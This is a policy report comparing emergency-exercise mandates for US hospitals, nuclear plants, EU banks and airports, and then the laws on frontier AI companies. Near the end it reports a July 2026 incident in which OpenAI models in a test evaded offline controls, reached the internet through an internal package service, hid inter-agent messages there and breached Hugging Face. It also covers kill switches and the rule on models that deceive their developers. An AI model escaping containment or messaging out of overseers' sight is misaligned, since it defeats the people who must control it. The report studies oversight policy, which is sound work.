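The rule covers more than 70,000 providers, so the average cost per provider is roughly $5,300 in the first year and $360 a year after that. A large hospital would pay far more than a small hospice. CMS concluded that the rule would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small organizations or small rural hospitals. GAO does not give separate figures for hospitals or for exercises.

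CMS's estimate of the recurring cost may be low because it counted only what the rule added to existing practice. CMS took this approach to paperwork when it assumed that exercises would create no extra paperwork for hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation. Suppose a hospital spends 280 staff hours a year on its main exercise, including planning and analysis, and 40 hours on a tabletop exercise. In its 2019 rule, CMS valued a registered nurse's time at $71 an hour, the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overhead. At that rate, the two exercises would cost about $22,700.

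If all 4,793 hospitals then in Medicare spent the same amount, the total would be $109 million a year. The 1,345 hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation would account for $31 million of that, and CMS expected most of them to be running some kind of drill already. The hours in this example are invented, but it shows how exercises could cost hospitals a lot in total while the federal requirement added little to that cost.

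### What an hourly wage leaves out

CMS values staff time at what the hospital pays for it, but an hour of a nurse's time may be worth more to patients. If 30 nurses spend a morning carrying volunteers downstairs, the hospital must pay other nurses to cover the wards, postpone some care, or leave the remaining staff with more patients each. Overtime pay would raise the cost above the $71 rate, while delayed care would not appear in the hospital's accounts. The choice is hardest for hospitals already short of nurses, which may also be the ones that most need to find out how they would cope in an emergency.

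Exercises also use other organizations' resources. A county that sends two ambulances and a fire crew to a hospital's exercise has fewer available for real calls. The hospital may also have to pay to fix problems the exercise reveals, and new radios or a larger generator could easily cost more than the exercise. The rule doesn't always require those purchases, so it's debatable whether they count as a cost of the requirement.

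CMS put no dollar value on the benefits either, saying only in general terms that making providers plan for disasters would help keep people safe. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the rule would need to prevent only two or three deaths a year nationwide to justify its estimated annual cost of $25 million. Twelve people died at Hollywood Hills alone. This calculation assumes that the $25 million estimate is about right, which CMS's more recent figures give reason to doubt.

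### The 2026 paperwork estimate

Federal agencies must estimate how much time their paperwork takes and get approval for it from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In February 2026, CMS asked OMB to reinstate its approval for the emergency preparedness rule, and put the annual cost to providers, excluding nursing homes, at $401,106,506.

| Estimate | What it covers | Hours | Cost |
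|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first year | Whole rule | Not given | $373 million |
| 2016, each later year | Whole rule | Not given | About $25 million |
| 2016, paperwork | Whole rule | 3,089,505 | $279.7 million |
| 2026, paperwork each year | Whole rule, without nursing homes | 1,215,158 or 1,251,158 | $401.1 million |

The request gives the total hours as 1,215,158 in its summary table and 1,251,158 in its written explanation, probably because someone swapped two digits. The table's arithmetic supports the lower number, since it subtracts 45,316 from 1,260,474, but the 45,316 could itself have been calculated from a mistyped total. The two totals differ by only 3 percent. Either way, CMS expects the paperwork to take between 1.2 and 1.3 million hours a year, or about 22 hours per provider with nursing homes excluded.

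The cost figure is much more doubtful, because it implies that each hour of paperwork costs at least $320, compared with about $91 in 2016. In 2019, CMS valued even a surgeon's time at $242 an hour. Wages have risen since then, but managers, nurses and office staff do most of this work. Equipment doesn't seem to explain the difference, because CMS entered zero in the field for costs other than staff time. At the 2016 rate, the same hours would cost roughly $110 million to $114 million.

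Even that lower figure is more than four times the $25 million a year that CMS predicted for the entire rule. CMS may have counted work in 2026 that it treated as existing practice in 2016, or its original forecast may have been too low. The $401 million is not the cost of the exercises, and the hours are a better guide to their burden than the dollar figures.

CMS gave several reasons for the small fall from the previous estimate of 1,260,474 hours. It had left out nursing homes, added rural emergency hospitals, separated one-time work at newly certified providers from recurring work, and accounted for the less frequent training and outpatient exercises allowed since 2019. Leaving out some 15,000 nursing homes should have reduced the total substantially, so other parts of the estimate probably grew. The net change is therefore a poor measure of how much paperwork CMS saved by halving outpatient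 exercises.

The estimate also leaves out much of what an exercise involves. It mainly covers the time spent writing and reviewing plans, procedures, and training and testing materials. For example, it includes the time an emergency manager spends writing a flood scenario, but it may not include the four hours that 50 people then spend acting it out.

### Why CMS loosened the rule in 2019

CMS proposed the changes in September 2018, only ten months after providers had to start complying (CMS 2018). It was acting on a January 2017 executive order to reduce regulation and on its own "Patients Over Paperwork" initiative, and it wanted to remove requirements that took resources away from patient care. The proposal also covered many other subjects, including transplant centers and portable X-rays. CMS asked for comments that included data or evidence.

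The American Hospital Association (AHA) welcomed a CMS proposal to ease the conditions of participation, and its president, Rick Pollack, called the regulatory burden on hospitals "substantial and unsustainable". He was describing the combined burden of all the rules, so his complaint is weaker evidence that emergency exercises in particular cost too much.

In a 2019 press release, CMS said it expected the final rule to save $647 million a year in 2016 dollars, as calculated for the executive order. This figure covers the whole rule, so the savings from requiring fewer exercises can't be separated out. Hospitals gained nothing from that change, though they could save some money by running a cheaper second exercise and by reviewing plans and holding training less often.

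CMS received more than 300 comments on emergency preparedness, according to its *Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction* (2019). Most of those about exercises supported separate requirements for inpatient and outpatient providers. Some commenters argued that outpatients can generally look after themselves in an emergency, whereas inpatients may be "incapable of self-preservation." A patient on a ventilator, for example, can't leave a burning building without help.

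CMS agreed that the two kinds of provider differed. It said it wanted a testing requirement that was "realistic and attainable", did not harm patients' health and safety, and took account of the people each provider served. CMS had never proposed cutting the number of hospital exercises, so keeping two a year was not a concession to critics.

The distinction makes sense for evacuations but less so for long disruptions. A dialysis patient can walk out of a clinic during a flood and still be in danger a few days later if no other clinic can treat them. The 2019 rule nevertheless gave dialysis clinics the same relief as other outpatient providers.

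One commenter warned that different exercise schedules might discourage providers from working together. A hospital must look for a community exercise every year, but a surgery center now needs one only every second year, so the hospital may find fewer partners. CMS replied that it did not intend this and expected providers to keep collaborating. It added that they all still needed a communication plan and a way to share patients' medical information.

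One commenter asked CMS to leave the rule alone and strengthen its standards for nursing homes, as the Senate investigators of the Hollywood Hills deaths had recommended. Another asked for a five-year delay in the changes because some facilities were still working to comply with the original rule. CMS rejected the delay because it said lighter duties should not be hard to adopt.

The proposal to cut training from every year to every two years drew the strongest opposition, with most commenters against it. Advocates for nursing home residents argued that staff turnover was high, owners changed and residents' needs shifted, and they described how badly some homes had handled recent disasters. CMS found this evidence "compelling" and kept yearly training for nursing homes. It also kept their yearly plan reviews, citing residents' vulnerability.

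A few other providers had made similar points about their own staff turnover and about the closure of facilities that were meant to take their patients, but CMS made the cut for them anyway. CMS seems to have treated nursing homes differently because their advocates had supplied a detailed account of actual failures, while the case for other providers was more general. Hospitals also have high staff turnover, and a nurse who joins soon after one training session could now work for nearly two years after the initial course before the next one.

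Critics also objected when CMS stopped requiring providers to document their attempts to contact emergency officials. They said that state surveyors had no other way to verify the contact, and that new employees relied on the records. CMS answered that providers must still have a process for cooperating with officials. That didn't address the objection, because a provider can have a written process and never use it.

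### The 2025 requests for ideas

In 2025, the federal government began another search for rules to cut. CMS asked the public which Medicare requirements it should simplify or remove, and gave the conditions of participation as an example. It acknowledged that these conditions are meant to protect patients, but said they could duplicate state requirements or have "no measurable impact" on the quality of care.

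By that standard, the exercise requirement is vulnerable because studies of its effect are lacking. But it may still have an effect that nobody has measured.

OMB made a similar request for ideas across the government. AHA (2025) replied in May with recommendations on billing and administration, quality and patient safety, telehealth, and the workforce. It cited research estimating that administrative tasks account for 25 to 30 percent of health care spending. One of its top requests was for CMS to make all its experimental payment models voluntary. Emergency preparedness was not one of its four headings, although exercises could fall under quality and patient safety.

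CMS sent a proposal to OMB for review the following year. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, reported in *Deregulation Proposed Rule Under Review at OMB* (2026) that the review had begun by July 2. It expected the proposal to draw on the replies to the 2025 requests. At that stage, the public could see only a short abstract, in which CMS promised to modernize the conditions of participation and reduce burden.

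### The November 2026 proposal

CMS issued the proposed rule, "Cutting Administrative Requirements for Excellence in Patient Care", on November 5, 2026, and published it in the Federal Register on November 10. *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, reported that CMS expected the package to save about $320 million a year across 21 types of provider. Nursing homes account for $142.6 million of the savings and hospitals for $123.2 million. The public can comment until January 11, 2027.

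For hospitals, the most prominent change is the repeal of yearly training in "emergency services readiness". CHA's *OB Issue Brief* (2025), written by a hospital association, traces this duty to a November 2024 rule on obstetric services. Despite its name, the duty is not part of the 2016 emergency preparedness rule. It covers everyday treatment of people who arrive needing urgent care. An emergency nurse might learn to treat a woman bleeding heavily after giving birth, for example, whereas an exercise might test how the whole hospital would manage without power.

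| | Emergency services readiness training | Emergency exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Where the duty appears | Section 482.55(c)(3) | Section 482.15(d)(2) |
| In force for hospitals since | July 2025 | November 2017 |
| What hospitals must do | Train the relevant staff every year, record it and show that they know the material | Test the emergency plan twice a year, analyze the results and revise the plan as needed |
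| November 2026 proposal | Repeal | Not among the main changes that Gayed reported |

The other main repeals for hospitals cover training on patient transfers, and obstetric training and quality rules due to start on January 1, 2027. These are also separate from the exercise requirement. However, the proposed rule is 134 pages long and this list covers only the highlights, so the rule may also contain a smaller amendment to section 482.15 that could change the exercise requirement. A proposed rule has no legal effect until CMS finalizes it, so in December 2026 hospitals must still hold two exercises a year.

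Exercises would probably look much more expensive if CMS counted the time of everyone who takes part. By comparison, when CMS introduced the readiness training, it estimated that hospitals would spend $173 million and 1.6 million staff hours on it each year, or around $37,000 and 340 hours for each of the roughly 4,700 hospitals in Medicare. CMS expected this one training duty to take more hours at hospitals alone than all the paperwork of the emergency preparedness rule takes at tens of thousands of providers.

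The $173 million is not a reliable guide to what the repeal would save, because it is larger than the $123.2 million that CMS now expects hospitals to save from the whole package. CMS may have lowered its estimate of the training's cost, or subtracted the cost of new duties from the total. For instance, the package would add consent requirements for collecting birth tissue, which would cost hospitals and patients about $69 million a year.

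CMS's argument for the repeal could also be used against exercises. According to Gayed, CMS believes that hospitals already have to prove the same competence several times under overlapping rules and accreditation standards, so a separate training duty adds paperwork without making patients safer. CMS rejected much the same objection to exercises in 2016, but would find it harder to reject now.

### Should hospitals have a lighter duty?

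The best argument for a lighter requirement is that CMS has never shown that the benefits exceed the full cost. Its estimates leave out care that patients lose because of the requirement, and its dollar figures from 2016 and 2026 are hard to reconcile. Hospitals also face many other rules. Each may look manageable alone, but a small rural hospital may have one person handling most of them.

Repeal would probably save less than the headline figures. Providers have already spent most of the first-year cost. Accredited hospitals would still have to satisfy their accreditor, which required two tests a year before CMS did. The savings would come mainly from hospitals that hold exercises only because of the federal rule, and their staff would lose the most practice. Even the doubtful $401 million is less than 0.1% of the more than $1 trillion that American hospitals spend each year.

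CMS could compromise by requiring only one exercise a year, but dropping the tabletop discussion would save little because it is cheap. The main exercise costs much more, but it makes staff act under time pressure, and health workers in Manchester credited their real-time exercise more often than their tabletop. On this evidence, two exercises a year are a reasonable minimum for hospitals.

The case for reducing the paperwork around exercises is better. CMS could supply a one-page form for recording what went wrong, who will fix it and by when, and accept it in place of a longer report. A hospital could complete it in an hour or two, and a surveyor could check whether the hospital had made the corrections. Removing the records altogether would be a mistake, because surveyors would have little other evidence that a hospital had held an exercise.

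## How do other regulators make private companies exercise?

Hospitals run and judge their own exercises, while federal inspectors watch and assess the exercises at US nuclear power plants. In the European Union, the largest banks must let hired attackers try to break into their working computer systems under a regulator's supervision. US commercial airports have a lighter duty than hospitals, because they must hold one large exercise every three years, with almost no federal rules about its content.

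The regulators of nuclear plants, banks and airports all require fewer exercises than CMS does. Over six years, a hospital must hold 12 exercises, or fewer if a real emergency exempts it from any. A nuclear plant must hold three, plus smaller drills. A bank must run two tests, and an airport must hold two exercises.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires a company to hold an exercise with state and local governments before the first reactor at a site can run at full power. After that, the plant must test its emergency plan every two years. State and local authorities must test theirs on the same schedule, usually in the same exercise. These duties appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, as it stood in August 2026.

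The company writes the scenario but must send it to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. Over each eight-year cycle, its scenarios must include an armed attack on the plant, an emergency that quickly becomes severe, and one that releases little or no radiation. The low-release scenario is useful because staff who face a large release in every exercise may learn to recommend an evacuation without checking the evidence. CMS also tells hospitals to vary their scenarios, but only as guidance.

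The NRC added some of these duties in response to new threats. Its *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) made some voluntary protective measures compulsory and required every site to hold its first exercise simulating an attack by the end of 2015.

Inspectors follow the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), a procedure that took effect on July 1 and allots 80 to 85 hours of inspection to each exercise. They watch staff classify the emergency, notify the authorities, estimate radiation doses and recommend how to protect the public. A plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after warning signs reach its operators, and to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes.

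The inspectors also check how well the company judges its own performance. They keep their list of weaknesses confidential until the company has finished its critique and senior managers have reviewed it, and then compare the list with the critique. Suppose the operators take 22 minutes to declare an emergency. The company must correct the cause if its critique records the delay, and the NRC can treat the omission as a deficiency in itself if it doesn't. A hospital surveyor can't make this comparison, because the hospital's own account is usually the only one.

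Inspectors also check whether the people running the exercise prompt the players, and whether weaknesses from earlier exercises have returned. If a weakness has returned, they examine how the company tried to correct it. One good performance does not prove that the company has solved a problem, because a particularly well-drilled team may have been on duty.

FEMA evaluates the state and local response outside the plant, such as how officials alert residents. A federal regulation on FEMA's program requires each state with a commercial nuclear plant to participate fully in a joint exercise at least every two years. Hospitals have no similar guarantee that a partner will join their exercises.

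### What happens when a plant fails

The NRC can require a plant to repeat an inadequate exercise, which it calls a remedial exercise. Its procedure gives four possible grounds:

- staff knew too much about the scenario in advance, for example because they had recently practiced it
- the scenario gave them no chance to show key skills
- the organizers ran the scenario in a way that removed that chance
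- staff performed too poorly for the NRC to conclude that they had kept those skills

Only the last of these concerns how well the staff performed. The others let the NRC reject an exercise for being too easy or too predictable. A hospital surveyor has no clear basis for doing that.

Even after a satisfactory exercise, the company must correct every weakness its critique identifies, whereas a hospital need only revise its plan "as needed". In May 2026, the NRC issued a guide with separate flowcharts for rating how serious it is when a company critiques an exercise poorly or fails to correct a weakness (NRC, 2026). If the NRC doubts that preparedness is good enough to protect the public, and the company does not fix the problem within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action.

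A company can also face consequences for weaknesses in a county's plan. FEMA can withdraw its approval of state and local plans, and the *Memorandum of Understanding Between NRC and FEMA* in the Code of Federal Regulations links such withdrawals to NRC enforcement. The NRC has agreed to work with companies to help state and local governments correct these weaknesses.

The public learns more about these exercises than about hospital exercises. FEMA holds a public meeting where the NRC gives its preliminary view of whether the exercise was adequate. The NRC does not announce possible findings against the company at the meeting, but it later issues an inspection report.

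### The Shoreham exercise, 1986

The best-known failed exercise took place at Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company had built the plant but still needed a license to run it at full power. New York State and Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning because they did not believe people could evacuate Long Island safely. The company decided to have its own employees do the work of local officials, and tested this arrangement in February 1986 while FEMA evaluators watched.

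During the exercise, the evaluators introduced two imaginary truck accidents that blocked evacuation routes, and the company's staff were slow to respond. In February 1988, an NRC licensing board ruled that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the emergency plan, including flaws in communication and training. The company held another exercise that June.

The NRC granted the full-power license in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the state to close Shoreham, which never operated commercially. Political opposition did more to close the plant than the exercise did, but the 1986 exercise gave the licensing board specific evidence that the plan would not work as written, and the company had to hold another exercise before it could get its license. The seven Louisiana nursing homes that evacuated to a warehouse in 2021 never had to demonstrate their plans to inspectors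 in a comparable way.

### Large banks in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", in which specialists try to break into a firm using the methods of criminals or hostile states that might really attack it. The law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) requires a test at least every three years, though a regulator can ask a firm to test more or less often. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. It must also run on the live systems that customers use, so a badly run test could interrupt real payments.

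National regulators choose which firms must test. According to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.26*, a compliance guide, they consider a firm's impact, its importance to financial stability and its technology risks. The firm proposes the scope of the test, but the regulator must validate it. The scenario comes from research into the threats to that firm. A bank cannot, for example, choose to test only a little-used website when its payment system is the more likely target.

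The largest banks must also hire outside testers. *DORA*, by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains that this applies to "significant" institutions, which the European Central Bank normally supervises directly. Other selected firms can use their own employees for some tests.

Only a small group inside the bank knows that the attack is a test, and the defenders are not part of it, according to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*, an online guide to the law. This makes the test more realistic than a hospital exercise, which lasts a few hours and is usually known to staff in advance. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, from the same site. The testers then have four weeks to write their report. The defenders must write their own report and go through the attack with the testers within ten weeks.

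Suppose the testers trick an employee into revealing a password, reach the payment system and remain there undetected until the test ends. The bank has performed badly but has not failed in any legal sense. It must send its regulator a summary of the findings and its plans for fixing them. The regulator then attests that the bank carried out the test properly, but does not certify that the bank is secure. A bank that refused to test, or left out an important system without permission, would be in much more trouble than one whose defenses failed.

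This resembles the hospital rule, which also has no pass mark. But the bank's regulator helps set the test and routinely receives the results, while CMS sees a hospital's results only if a surveyor asks for them. Neither law requires the organization to publish its findings. Secrecy is easier to justify for a bank, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help real attackers.

The EU requirement is too new to judge by its results. The detailed technical standard took effect on July 8, 2025, according to Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements*, and firms have until January 17, 2028 to complete their first round of tests.

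### Commercial airports in the United States

Airports need a Class I certificate to serve scheduled flights by large airliners. A single sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations requires every airport with this certificate to hold a full-scale exercise of its emergency plan at least once every 36 months. The section, titled *Airport emergency plan*, has no instructions on who should write the scenario, who should observe the exercise or what the airport should record. Most of these airports belong to cities, counties or public authorities, so the rule is a weaker model for regulating private companies than the nuclear and banking rules.

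The section is much more specific about the plan. An airport must prepare for crashes, bombs, fuel fires, hijackings and several other emergencies. As far as practicable, it must arrange medical care and transport for everyone aboard the largest airliner it can expect to serve. It must also review the plan every year with all the organizations with duties under it, including fire departments and medical services. The review usefully supplements the exercise because phone numbers and staff can change several times in the three years between exercises.

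EMS World's *FAA mandate tests multi-agency response to airport emergencies* (2016) describes an exercise at Richmond International Airport in Virginia that April. In the scenario, an incoming plane hit a flock of birds and suffered engine failure. The airport used its own fire and rescue crews but also needed considerable help from outside agencies. A nearby hospital that took part could count an exercise like this as its main one for the year if the scenario suited it.

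The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask an airport for the records it must keep. If the airport fails to hold the exercise, the FAA can fine it or take action against its certificate. But an airport that holds a chaotic exercise has still met the 36-month requirement. Unlike a hospital, it has no explicit duty to analyze its response and revise its plan. The airport rule is stricter in one respect. It has no exemption for real emergencies, so an airport that dealt with a crash last year must still hold its exercise on time.

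### What would it cost to watch hospitals' exercises?

The stricter mandates apply to far fewer organizations than CMS's rule, which covers more than 70,000 providers, including about 4,700 hospitals. The United States has roughly 55 sites with operating nuclear reactors, and EU regulators select only some of the financial firms covered by DORA for penetration testing.

The NRC needs 80 to 85 inspection hours to watch one exercise, or about 2,200 to 2,300 hours a year to watch one at every nuclear site every two years. CMS would need 188,000 hours a year to watch one at every hospital on the same schedule, at 80 hours each. At $91 an hour, the average implied by CMS's 2016 paperwork estimate, that would cost about $17 million a year, or 4 percent of the $397 million a year that CMS was spending on surveys before the pandemic. Watching exercises at all 70,000 providers would cost about $255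 million a year, or 64 percent.

These figures are rough. They leave out travel and training, but a small hospice would need much less than 80 hours. They suggest that CMS could afford to have inspectors watch hospitals' exercises, though probably not everyone else's. Finding qualified inspectors might be harder than paying them, because the state agencies already have staffing problems.

Inspection is also only part of the cost. FEMA needs its own evaluators at nuclear plants, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 353* (1991) sets fees for its work on particular sites. Plants, counties and states must also supply the staff who take part. For banks, the testers are a large expense. At an invented rate of €1,500 a day each, five testers would cost €450,000 over 12 weeks, not counting research into likely threats or repairs. Few small hospitals could afford anything close to that.

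Even the airport rule requires substantial staff time at a large airport. Denver International Airport, with about 1,375 employees, had two full-time employees and a manager working on exercises, according to a National Academies case study. Its exercise budget varied greatly from year to year with the types of exercise it held.

There is little direct evidence that the extra scrutiny leads to better responses. No US reactor accident has required a mass evacuation since the NRC introduced its modern emergency planning rules in 1980, so nobody can check whether highly rated plants handle one better than poorly rated plants. The main argument for outside evaluation is that evaluators can see things that a surveyor reading documents cannot.

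### The NRC is loosening its oversight

The NRC has loosened its exercise requirement for nuclear plants. Plants used to exercise every year. In 1992, a Virginia utility petitioned for a two-year interval, and the NRC (1996) adopted it in a rule that took effect in July 1996.

The latest cuts affect inspections more than exercises. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports cuts of about 38 percent in resources for safety inspections and 50 percent for security inspections. Three emergency preparedness inspections, including the one on drills, will happen every two years instead of every year. Inspectors will still watch the main exercise.

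The NRC argues that some inspections used a lot of resources but produced very few findings, and that plants already had strong practices in areas such as emergency preparedness. This argument is reasonable if plants would perform just as well with fewer inspections. But if companies prepare carefully because they expect inspectors, the inspections that the NRC is cutting are part of the reason there were so few findings.

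The NRC is also giving companies a larger role in a separate kind of exercise, in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. The NRC runs these exercises now, but after the current three-year cycle, each company will run its own while NRC inspectors watch. Companies can already choose to write more of the scenario, although the NRC still selects the targets and the type of attack.

Finding its own faults can count against a company, as it can against a hospital. Under a revision approved in early 2026, a problem of low to moderate significance no longer counts toward stricter NRC oversight if the company found it first, though inspectors still check that the company has dealt with it. CMS has no equivalent reward for hospitals.

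More changes may follow. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed letting all types of reactor use "performance-based" emergency planning, which gives companies more freedom in how they meet safety goals. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that a presidential order set a November 23 deadline for the NRC's rewritten rules. The table therefore uses the nuclear and airport rules as they stood in August 2026.

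| | US hospital | US nuclear plant | Large EU bank | US Class I airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Two exercises a year | One exercise every two years, plus drills | One test at least every three years, unless the regulator changes the interval | One full-scale exercise at least every three years |
| Who writes the scenario | The hospital, or the organizers of a community exercise | The company, which sends it to the NRC 60 days ahead | Specialists who study real threats; the regulator validates the scope | Not specified, so normally the airport and its partners |
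| Who watches | The hospital's own staff or people it invites | NRC inspectors at the plant and FEMA evaluators outside it | Outside testers, under the regulator's supervision | Not specified |
| What counts as failure | Not holding, analyzing or documenting the exercise | A poor test, lost skills, a critique that misses weaknesses, or uncorrected weaknesses | Not carrying out the test as the law requires | Not holding the exercise on time |
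| What follows | A citation and a plan of correction; in extreme cases, loss of Medicare payment | Correction, a repeat exercise or a formal finding; in extreme cases, shutdown | No attestation, and possible penalties under national law | Possible fines or action against the airport's certificate |
| Who sees the results | The hospital, and surveyors who ask for them | The NRC, FEMA and, in part, the public | The bank, its testers and its regulator | The airport and its partners, and the FAA if it asks for records |
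| How many organizations | About 4,700 | Roughly 55 sites | Only firms that regulators select | Several hundred |

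## What emergency exercises do frontier AI companies hold, and what must they hold by law?

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require frontier AI companies to hold emergency exercises. They require the largest developers to plan for serious incidents, report them, or both. OpenAI says its teams talk through emergency scenarios, but its public statement includes no dates or results. It has published much more about its systems for containing and stopping models, which it strengthened after an automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.

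### What could go wrong

The main emergencies a frontier AI company could face are theft of a model, serious misuse, and a model acting outside its developer's control. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run the model on other computers, where the developer could not switch it off.

Misuse of AI has already caused harm. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Executives at the leading companies expect a larger incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

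OpenAI lost control of some of its models in July 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the fullest account cited here. During an internal test of hacking skills, the models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet through an internal service for storing software packages, which they also used to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

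Each emergency needs a different response. A company can close a hacker's accounts or stop a runaway research job, but neither step would recover stolen weights. A company that had rehearsed only a shutdown might not know whom to call about a theft.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

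Such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The company must review the framework at least once a year, but it does not have to test its response plan in an exercise.

The words "comply with" could still make an exercise compulsory. If a company wrote in its framework that it would rehearse its response to the theft of a model every year, it would have to do so, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it did not. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to leave such promises out.

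The law has firmer rules on reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the legislative summary in State of California's *SB 53*, the office must also set up a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

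But few incidents meet the definition. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No deaths or injuries were reported from the Hugging Face breach, so it would probably have to qualify under the deception clause, and lawyers could dispute whether it does.

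New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, but gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Like California's law, it requires a written framework but doesn't require the company to rehearse it.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Under Article 55, their developers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

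Article 55 does require one kind of test, "adversarial testing of the model", in which people or programs try to make the model behave dangerously. Suppose testers find that a model will help design a computer virus if they phrase the request as fiction. They still wouldn't know how quickly the company's staff would notice a customer doing the same thing, or who could cut off that customer's access at 3 a.m.

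The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for a first report that depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, such as to people's health or property

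The chapter also covers testing a company's security with simulated attacks and having a team ready to handle breaches. These measures are closer to an emergency exercise, since defenders may have to respond to the simulated attack. But the chapter does not require executives, engineers and outside agencies to practice managing an emergency together. It also does not require a regulator to supervise the attack, as EU law does for the largest banks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

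### Kill switches and the proposals in Congress

California has come closest to requiring regular tests. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order requiring state officials to work toward a "kill switch" for frontier models and regularly verify that it functions, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar idea in 2024.

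The order directs state agencies, so it does not by itself require a company to build or test anything. It also concerns equipment, and testing equipment does not show whether people are prepared to respond in an emergency. A hospital that starts its generator every month knows the generator works, but may not know whether the night staff can find the flashlights. Similarly, a kill switch could pass every check while managers disagreed about who had the authority to use it.

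The opening clauses of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also mention a new law under which the state will certify independent organizations to review AI models and systems for safety risks. Those organizations could in principle observe exercises, though their stated task is to review the technology and recommend improvements.

Two bills in Congress also deal with shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of shutdowns with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September, Stan reports.

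Three broader proposals would create a federal regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see how staff handled a real incident. None of the main provisions that Transformer describes would require companies to hold exercises, though a new regulator might add that requirement later.

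President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government could use that time to look for dangerous abilities, but early access does not test how a company would respond if something went wrong later.

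| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to plan or report | Duty to test the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Framework that covers incident response; reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None, unless the company promises one in its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Written framework; reports within 72 hours | None |
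| EU AI Act | In force | Reports "without undue delay"; cybersecurity protection | None, but developers must test the model itself |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary | First reports within 2 to 15 days | Tests of security, but no company-wide emergency exercise |
| California's September 2026 order | In force for state agencies | Officials to advance a kill switch | Officials to check the switch regularly |
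| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Companies to obey federal orders to slow down or shut down a system | None among the main provisions reported |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Two bills and a draft | New federal regulator and evaluations of models | None among the main provisions reported |
| June 2026 federal executive order | In force | Voluntary early access for the government | None among the main provisions reported |

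### What happened to OpenAI's "safety drills"?

OpenAI once promised emergency drills much like those required of hospitals. In December 2023 it published a draft Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks from its models. The draft included "safety drills" to prepare the company for fast-moving emergencies and to test how it would cope with pressure from its own business and culture. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, would call the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year.

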